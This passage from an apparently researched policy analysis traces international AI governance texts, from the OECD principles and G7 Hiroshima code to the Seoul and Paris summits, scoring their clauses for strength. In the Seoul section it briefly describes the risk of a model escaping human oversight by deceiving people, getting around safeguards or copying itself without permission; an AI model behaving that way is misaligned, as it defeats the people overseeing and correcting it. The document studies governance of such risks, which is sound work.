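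In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) linked this clause to discussions about humans losing control over AI, a key topic at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The passage does not mention Takamatsu, though the clause looks like the emergency stop of 2016. Overriding a system is close to stopping it, and repairing it is close to correcting its "wrong trains of thought", but decommissioning goes further than anything in the newspaper report. The update had other reasons too. In an interview just before the summit, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yoshiki Takeuchi, named transparency and misinformation as issues, according to The Japan News' *OECD set to revise principles on AI in 2024* (2023).

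The 2024 clause is more specific than the Takamatsu handout, which did not spell out what control meant, but it is also narrower. The handout called for human control at all times, while the OECD's mechanisms apply only once a system threatens harm or misbehaves. The clause also does not require human involvement, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it. The OECD explains in its background note that people should be able to override systems "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause. The ​qualifier "as appropriate" weakens the clause further, and the report to ministers had described the clause without it.

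The table compares the wordings. The figures in brackets are the points for obligation, precision, delegation and coverage, in that order. Turin has no row because the ministers there adopted no principles for developers.

| Text | Human control | Score | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu handout, 2016 | "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans" | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) | Give consideration to avoiding danger to life and body | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) |
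| Japan's draft guidelines, 2017 | "Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | Take into consideration that systems will not harm life, body or property through devices | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Safeguards for rights, "such as capacity for human determination" | 1 (0, 1, 0, 0) | No "unreasonable safety risk"; systematic risk management | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
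| G20 principles, 2019 | Same as OECD | 1 (0, 1, 0, 0) | Same as OECD | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| OECD Recommendation, 2024 | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks"; systematic risk management | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |

No clause scores above 2 out of 7 for soft law, so they had little strength to lose. All are advice, and none lets an outsider check a developer. The OECD's committee monitors the Recommendation, but it reviews governments' reports on their policies and does not inspect AI systems.

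Japan's control clause lost its point for precision in 2017 because nobody can show that a developer failed to pay attention. The OECD's 2019 clause regained that point because people can check for a safeguard, but it lost the point for coverage because it no longer concerned serious harm. Its total therefore stayed the same as in 2017. The 2024 clause has the same score as the 2016 handout. It describes the required mechanisms better, but the scale is too coarse to show this. The G20 kept the OECD's wording, even though it brought in governments with very different political systems, but the text had a weaker status there.

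### How much of the OECD text was Japanese

In the current AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its economy ministry say that Japan led discussions at the G7, the G20 and the OECD, starting with the Takamatsu proposal. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* goes further and says that the OECD's principles reflect the eight principles Japan proposed. An OECD slide deck, *AISIS outcomes*, puts the Takamatsu meeting first in its AI timeline, but the OECD's website starts with the organization's own 2016 forum and leaves Takamatsu out.

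There is good evidence that Japan started the process. Its minister proposed the subject and named the OECD as a partner. Her ministry then co-hosted the conference. One of its officials worked on the principles at the OECD, and another contributed to the expert group. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Japan was a norm entrepreneur that worked through the OECD.

There is much less evidence that Japan wrote the content of the OECD principles. The Japanese and OECD texts both call for transparency, security, safety, privacy and accountability, but so did many others of the period. The more distinctive Japanese ideas are a better test of influence. Controllability and user assistance are not among the OECD's principles, and the collaboration principle's concern with interoperability appears only in the recommendations to governments. The OECD text also covers much that the one-line Japanese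 principles do not, including inclusive growth, labour rights, traceability and a person's ability to challenge an AI system's decision.

Some of this plausibly came from other members of the expert group. At the time of the group's first meeting in September 2018, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) asked for "human-in-command requirements" and obligatory testing in its paper *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but it did not get the testing. The United States had three officials in the group. One of them, Jim Kurose of the National Science Foundation, and a French researcher led the subgroup on the AI lifecycle, a concept central to the OECD's safety principle. IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI were also represented, so developers had a say in the rules addressed to them.

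Two officials of the European Commission were members too. The EU published its ethics guidelines only in April 2019, a month after the OECD committee had approved its draft, so the OECD cannot have copied the final version. Agence Europe nevertheless reported in *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people* that the G20 had followed "the example of the European Union and the OECD". European influence is easier to see in 2024, when the OECD adopted the phrase "human agency and oversight", which is very similar to the terms Ichikawa uses to summarise the EU's 2019 guidelines.

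Canada had one member and was planning an international panel on AI with France. The OECD's committee was told to take that panel into account. But the list of members shows only who had the opportunity to shape the text, so it does not establish that Sudoh, Hirano or Canada's member influenced it.

The OECD's work also influenced Japan. In March 2019 its Cabinet Office published "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI", which Ichikawa describes as a response to issues surrounding the OECD's principles. After the OECD published its text, the economy ministry took over the lead on AI governance from the ministry that had drafted the 2016 handout.

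Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, gives a more restrained account than her officials. In a message to governments that support the Hiroshima process, the G7's later work on generative AI, Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, recalled proposing international discussions in 2016, "leading to the compilation of the 'AI R&D Guidelines'". She then turned to 2023. She did not mention the OECD or G20 principles, or human control, but she called AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy.

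### Who adheres now

Saudi Arabia joined the OECD Recommendation in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts it among ten adherents from outside the OECD. With the 38 OECD members, that makes 48 states, plus the European Union. Adherence is separate from membership of the Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. India, for example, belongs to the partnership but was not among the adherents the OECD listed in December 2023.

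Adherence has led to many policies, but few concern the most dangerous systems. By early 2024, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. The OECD found that most strategies focused on growth, well-being, human-centred values, research and skills. Its examples of governments applying the safety principle were laws on self-driving cars, impact assessments for automated decisions in Canada's federal agencies, and efforts to make data traceable. These measures are sensible, but none requires a developer to show that it can shut down a powerful model.

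The Recommendation has spread slowly since its adoption. It began with 42 states because the OECD's members adopted it together, and it gained only six more in the following six years. The G20 version adds at most five others: China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. That brings the total to no more than 53, well short of the 65 states at which a cascade becomes likely under Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb.

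## The White House commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House. Three months later the G7, under Japan's presidency, published a code of conduct for AI developers. The code had a counterpart to each promise, and much of its language came from the promises, some of it almost word for word. When Japan last held the presidency, in 2016, it proposed its own principles for AI developers, but the G7 agreed to little more than further discussion.

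### A bargain in Washington

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, had accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The government got public promises without waiting for Congress. The companies could show they were acting, and they faced no penalty if they fell short. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

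Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the July 2023 version, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so a company behind the frontier could have signed without having to do anything under those clauses. For the September group, the government changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

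The White House also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Work on one had already begun. G7 leaders had set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan on 19 May. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code and propose it jointly to the G7, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*.

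While drafting the company commitments, American officials consulted 20 governments, including the other six G7 members. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these governments and describes the commitments as a complement to Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. In October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles for organisations that develop or use advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for developers.

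The code's authorship is harder to establish. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* traces the Commission's work on the code to 31 May, seven weeks before the White House published the commitments. The matching passages may therefore come from the commitments or from an earlier transatlantic draft. Either way, the American government and leading American companies had accepted the wording before the G7 published it.

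### Eight promises and eleven actions

Both texts refer to red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, and to a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The table matches the White House commitments with the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

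| White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima action | Copied | Softened or dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside help | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | Risks from weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication | "Significant attention" to these risks became attention "as appropriate" | Nuclear risks, models that train other models, chain reactions, mitigation |
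| 2. Share information on risks | 4. Share information and report incidents | A forum for common standards | A promise to set up or join a forum became advice | Incident reports, protection of intellectual property |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6. Invest in security controls | Insider-threat programme, secure storage | Access only for staff whose job requires it became "limited access" | Physical security, protection of servers and datasets, regular reviews |
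| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2. Find and fix flaws after release | Bounties, contests and prizes | A promise to offer them became encouragement to "consider" them | Monitoring for incidents and misuse |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | 7. Authenticate content | A tag that identifies the model or service but not the user | "Where technically feasible" | AI-generated content of all kinds, notices that a user is dealing with AI |
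| 6. Report what models can and cannot do | 3. Report what systems can and cannot do | A report on each significant release, with red-teaming results | The mention of dangerous capabilities disappeared, and the required contents became examples | Risks to human rights, regular updates |
| 7. Research bias, privacy and other social risks | 8. Research and reduce social, safety and security risks | Bias, privacy, protection of children | Stronger trust and safety teams | Disinformation, democratic values, environmental effects |
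| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 9. Use AI on the world's greatest challenges | Climate change, education in AI | Cancer detection, defence against cyberattacks | The UN's development goals, global health |

The other three actions are mostly new. Under action 5, developers should publish their policies for managing risk. Action 10 concerns technical standards, and action 11 concerns the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The American text mentioned standards and privacy only within other commitments.

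The clause on cyberattacks shows how closely the wording matches. Both documents list the ways a system can help people find and exploit software flaws, then add in the same words that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The code also contains the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", although no organisation had yet made any under the code. The phrase closely follows the White House's "Companies making this commitment" and looks like a remnant of a text that companies had signed.

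Some of the G7's additions made the code stronger than the White House commitments. The American companies had promised to test for dangers, while the G7 also asked developers to reduce the dangers they found. In the code's introduction, the G7 states that nobody should develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is close to a limit on acceptable risk, but the G7 did not define "substantial" or name anyone to decide what it means.

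The next table scores the five promises that bear most directly on safety, with the points for obligation, precision, delegation and coverage in brackets.

| Promise | White House | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 5 (1, 1, 1, 2) | 4 (0, 1, 1, 2) |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| Protecting model weights | 3 (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 (0, 0, 1, 1) |
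| Public reports on new models | 4 (1, 2, 0, 1) | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |

Every promise lost its point for obligation because the companies had made the promises themselves in Washington, while the G7 governments could only "call on" developers to act. Two promises also became less precise. None lost points for delegation, because the G7 kept the role that the American text gave to outside testers. This fits Acharya's argument that governments remove intrusive clauses that conflict with strong local norms, since no strong norm in the G7 countries conflicted with outside testing. The support is weak, however, because the American clauses were not very intrusive.

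### Japan as chair

Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo calls Japan's strategy "bridge-weaving diplomacy". Drawing on official documents, interviews and events from 2023 to 2025, she divides it into two stages. Japan first "bridged" the different approaches within the G7, working with the other members towards an agreement compatible with every approach. It then tried to "weave" that agreement into a wider framework through a group of supporting countries and cooperation with others, including ASEAN members. Takemi concludes that a middle power can use this strategy to make AI rules less fragmented and a liberal-democratic model of governance more legitimate.

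In 2023, the G7 members needed to reconcile different approaches to AI governance, as the EU was negotiating a binding law while the United States relied on voluntary promises. One sentence in the code accommodates both by providing that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions. The EU could treat the code as a stopgap until its AI Act applied, and the United States could treat it as an extension of its voluntary agreement with the companies.

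Japan's contribution is still difficult to separate from everyone else's. Within two weeks of the Hiroshima summit, the EU and the United States had agreed to prepare a joint code, so the two sides furthest apart already wanted a deal. Takemi has also advised the Japanese government, so she writes partly as an insider. Her argument is more convincing about what Japan did as convener than about who wrote the text.

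In her 2026 talk *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, she argues that the process worked because questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave governments a shared vocabulary before they had to agree on anything difficult. The OECD, for example, began by surveying G7 members on the risks and opportunities they saw in generative AI. Japan also had commercial reasons to keep the process going. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links the country's work on AI governance to "the global expansion of Japan's AI business".

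The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, the main result of the second stage, has grown to 57 countries and one region, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That is more than the 48 states behind the OECD Recommendation, but eight short of the 65 at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a cascade. A separate partners' community of 27 international organisations and companies helps governments carry out the process and encourages developers to report.

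Members of the Friends Group support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but need not adopt the code at home. Attendance at the group's meetings has not risen with membership. Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions came to the first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025 (NICT, *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, 2025). The second, in March 2026, had 190 participants from 35 countries and regions. Japan has also run a week-long course for AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries, which may do more than a plenary meeting to bring the G7's ideas into national ministries.

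### What the companies disclosed about their promises

The White House set up no way to monitor whether the American companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the original text, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to relevant staff. They scored the 16 signatories on all 30, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time. The whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed.

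OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced models, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 and 23 percent, because Palantir appears once with no points and once with full marks, but either figure would be the lowest for any commitment. The companies averaged 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who find flaws and 35 percent for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for all the risks on the White House's list. They were also the only two that scored for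 sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The highest score was 92 percent, for marking AI-generated content, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met most of that commitment by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. A developer that guards its weights carefully but has good reasons not to describe how scores zero, while one that publishes an impressive policy can still score well if its staff ignore it. The companies had promised public reports in only one of the eight commitments, so not reporting on the other seven did not break a promise. Some commitments also suited some signatories badly. Protecting weights, for instance, matters little to a company that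 trains few models of its own.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because the study has no comparable figures from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their business already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the apparent compliance is a selection effect, because the companies that found the promises easy to keep made them first.

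The researchers recommended that future commitments require companies to publish a standard report on what they have done about each promise, in a form that outsiders can verify. The OECD had launched something fairly close to the first part of this, the standard report, a few months earlier.

### How the OECD reporting framework works

The G7 had promised in the Hiroshima code to develop tools for monitoring it. Ministers repeated the promise in Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, and gave the task to the OECD. After a trial that summer, the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris.

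Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can file a report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. China does none of these, so Chinese developers are not eligible. The questions cover the eleven actions under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on AI systems
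- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- authenticating content
- researching and investing in safety
- advancing human and global interests

The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. Organisations must answer every question, declare that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months.

The OECD's staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do "not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for failing to report on time, giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that does not match its report. But since nobody at the OECD examines conduct, the last two grounds depend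 on a journalist, researcher or employee revealing the mismatch.

The framework makes the code somewhat stronger for those who take part. An organisation has to commit to the code to appear on the list, which restores the point for obligation that each clause lost in 2023. Each clause also gains a point for delegation, because an outside body receives reports. The five clauses in the table above therefore total 20 points for a company that files a report, the same as in the White House version. The total overstates the framework's strength, however, because an outside body that publishes reports earns the same point as one that tests models.

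### What the reports show

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Bogen and colleagues later reviewed 24, surveyed 110 people who work on or study AI, and interviewed people involved in the framework. Nine of the 24 reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from large organisations, but consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school also filed reports.

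The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two developers' tests would often have found a general policy from one and a list of links from the other.

Most organisations described how risk management decisions were supposed to be made, without making clear which measures were in place and which were only planned. They wrote about red-teaming but seldom gave error rates or test results. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which were about whether an organisation did something, not how it did it. They also noticed that some of the leading model developers, which had the most to report and the staff to report it, were vague about how their policies worked in practice and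 pointed to documents they had already published.

The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. It has separate routes for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. By the end of September, 31 organisations had used it, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

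The new version also includes questions about AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these reported specific ways to identify the risks, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and memory that an agent can use. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, asks what each tool could do without human action.

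Whole-system assessment matters because an agent's danger depends on what it can access. The same model is much riskier when connected to a company's payment system than in a chat window. If the reports are complete, 18 of the 26 organisations have not described such an assessment, and six reported no specific practice for identifying agents' risks at all. The Hiroshima code does not mention agents, though it refers to "tool use". The OECD could add the questions without governments having to renegotiate anything. Guzman and Meyer see this kind of flexibility as an advantage of soft law.

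### Who reports and who is missing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google probably did too. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in 2026. According to the OECD list, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI had filed nothing by 30 November 2026. Amazon filed in October 2025 but had not filed again. With Chinese developers ineligible, the framework leaves out several of the companies whose models matter most, including the main developers of models that anyone can download.

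Many organisations that pledged to report have not yet done so. When version 2.0 came out, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had pledged to use it. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. The OECD has since extended the deadline for reports to be included in its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework, fewer than half had filed when Bogen and colleagues wrote.

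Governments seem able to recruit companies at home to file reports, at least while they hold the G7 presidency. No French organisation reported in 2025. In 2026, when France chaired the G7 and a launch event was held in Paris, nine of the 31 reports came from France, more than from any other country. Japan, which had started the process, had the most reports in 2025. Most of the French newcomers, however, are users of AI or small application firms rather than developers of frontier models.

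### Is reporting without verification worth much?

Critics can make a strong case from these results, because a company chooses whether to report, what to reveal and how to describe it, and no one tests its answers. Bogen and colleagues warn that both observers and companies may come to see the reports as public relations or one more compliance exercise. They do not think public reporting alone will make companies manage risks well. They recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what the auditor found.

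The OECD presents the reports as a way to build trust, let organisations learn from one another and make practices more consistent between countries, which is less than critics ask of the framework. A common set of questions can also save work. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that EU rules also cover, so a company can use the same evidence for both.

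Bogen and colleagues found some evidence that preparing a report can help a company assign responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. This is plausible, especially for smaller firms with no safety department, but it rests largely on participants' own accounts. These benefits also do little about the most dangerous models, whose developers already had such policies before the framework existed.

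Comparability is harder to achieve, and companies have mixed feelings about it. A developer with strong practices benefits from a format that reveals its rivals' weaker ones, while those rivals have reason to prefer vagueness. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the filers and heard objections to a proposed system for scoring the reports. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make practices easier to count, but the answers are no better verified than the paragraphs they replace.

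The reports may be most useful to people outside the companies. Each is a dated, public statement that an organisation has declared accurate and that later events can contradict. Finnemore and Sikkink expected campaigners to enforce norms by exposing the gap between words and conduct, and a report at least puts the words on record. This only works if the report is specific. An investigation could disprove almost nothing in a claim of "regular" red-teaming, but a developer that names its tests and gives the results risks its reputation if they prove false.

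## Britain's safety summit and its successors in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Days after the G7 published its Hiroshima code, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Unlike the G7, the summit included China, and it focused on the risks of frontier models.

South Korea hosted the next summit after Bletchley in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair, followed by France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The summits had no secretariat to defend earlier wording, so each host could start again with its own draft. The number of countries endorsing the declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi, but the New Delhi text no longer included Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

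### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain lacks the American government's influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. But it could bring all three together. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, although the committee thought many fears about AI were exaggerated.

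The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the British government less sure that its light-touch policy was enough. It set up an AI Safety Institute, hosted the summit and urged other governments to act on the dangers of AI, but it passed no law of its own to regulate the development of frontier models.

The summit was meant to find the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

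The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and systems that do not follow human intentions. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

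That clause on developers scores 3 in total, with 0 for obligation, 1 for precision, 0 for delegation and 2 for coverage. The governments named several serious risks and a recognisable kind of action, but they only encouraged developers to take it and gave outsiders no role. The governments themselves promised to cooperate, support research and meet again.

The most concrete promise was made outside the declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before release. Four major developers had agreed to such testing, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the British institute access before release, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

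### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain widened the agenda to "safety, innovation and inclusivity" and produced two main government texts. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces with its annex. The leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes and took note of separate company promises. The strongest clause scores only 2 (0, 1, 0, 1).

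A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further, describing two kinds of severe risk in their Ministerial Statement. A model might give meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

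The thresholds clause scores 4 (1, 1, 0, 2), and no government clause in the series scores higher. The point for obligation is generous, since "plan" and "ambition" barely amount to a promise. A clause on outside evaluation also scores 4 (0, 1, 1, 2). It gets no point for obligation because ministers recognised their role in promoting such evaluation but did not promise to promote it.

China, one of the two countries that host most frontier developers, did not sign either text, so governments agreed on their most exact description of severe risk without it. Brazil and Ireland had signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed the Statement but had not signed at Bletchley.

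### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States; Mistral AI from France; Samsung and Naver from South Korea; two Emirati organisations; and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The AGORA database of AI policy documents includes a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

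The main promise was to publish a frontier safety framework before the French summit. Each company would follow the same steps:

- It assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them and gives examples.
- It checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is to doing so.
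- It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
- If no safeguards can do that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests suggest that a new model can do this, the company might block such requests and guard the model's weights more closely. If people could still easily get around the safeguards, the company's promise would require it to stop. This goes beyond a promise to test, because the company has announced in advance how it will respond to a bad result.

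The company, however, chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It should seek outside input on the thresholds, but its home government need be included only "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it explains why publicly, and it may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A company that wanted to release a risky model could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and still claim to have met its commitments.

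In the Seoul text, before turning to thresholds, the companies also promised to follow eight "current best practices", from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. These match the eight White House commitments of 2023 in the same order. Developers in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China thus took on commitments that Washington had agreed with American companies.

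The Seoul text replaced the White House's list of dangers that red-teaming should cover with the phrase "severe and novel threats". This loss of detail lowers the red-teaming promise's score from 5 points to 4 (1, 1, 1, 1).

The promise to publish a framework also scores 4 (1, 2, 0, 1), because anyone can check whether a company has published one by a given date. The promise not to develop or deploy scores only 3 (1, 1, 0, 1), although it would matter more if companies kept it. Neither promise names a specific danger. The ministers did name dangers, but they put no duty on companies. If a single text had combined those dangers with the companies' promises, each promise would have scored one point more.

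### Who published a framework

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework. This latest count comes from the tracker in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
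| Related document only (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework for severe risks. The leading American developers had all done so, but the three Chinese signatories and Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer, had not. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

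Sixty percent is a respectable rate for a promise that carries no penalty, but METR recorded only whether the documents existed and did not endorse their contents. Its page links to a Federation of American Scientists article that criticised such frameworks for underspecified thresholds and planned safeguards that were not cautious enough.

It is also unclear how many companies wrote a framework because of the Seoul summit. The UK government asked for frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already", and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs in 2023, so signing required little new work from them. Naver, G42 and Amazon published theirs after Seoul, which is better evidence of an effect, though they might have followed their competitors anyway.

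The idea behind the commitments has influenced at least some decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A threshold policy should work this way when the evidence is uncertain. No company is known to have cancelled a model because it could not bring the risk below its threshold, so the promise to stop remains untested.

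In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added five companies and mentioned the misuse of AI in "frontier fields".

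In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Its structure resembles the one companies accepted in Seoul, but it was written as an example for Chinese developers, who don't have to follow it. This looks more like local adaptation than refusal, since Chinese institutions took up the idea of thresholds and promoted it through their own bodies.

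### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and wanted it to deal with what AI was already doing. The organisers hoped to "demystify" the technology and planned to show 50 projects that served the UN's development goals, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They also launched a platform for AI in the public interest and put energy use on the agenda of a summit for the first time.

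The final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. HRD's later report, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, puts the number at 64. The signatories' priorities were access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

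Severe risk is almost absent from the text. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", a much narrower subject than the weapons and loss of control that ministers had described nine months earlier. The thresholds that those ministers had hoped to propose before Paris do not appear. The passage on safety scores 1 (0, 0, 0, 1).

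The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. Reuters reported that Washington did not immediately explain its decision. Singh and colleagues infer its position from Vice-President JD Vance's summit speech, which called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. On that view, even a mild statement about inclusion and sustainability went in the wrong direction.

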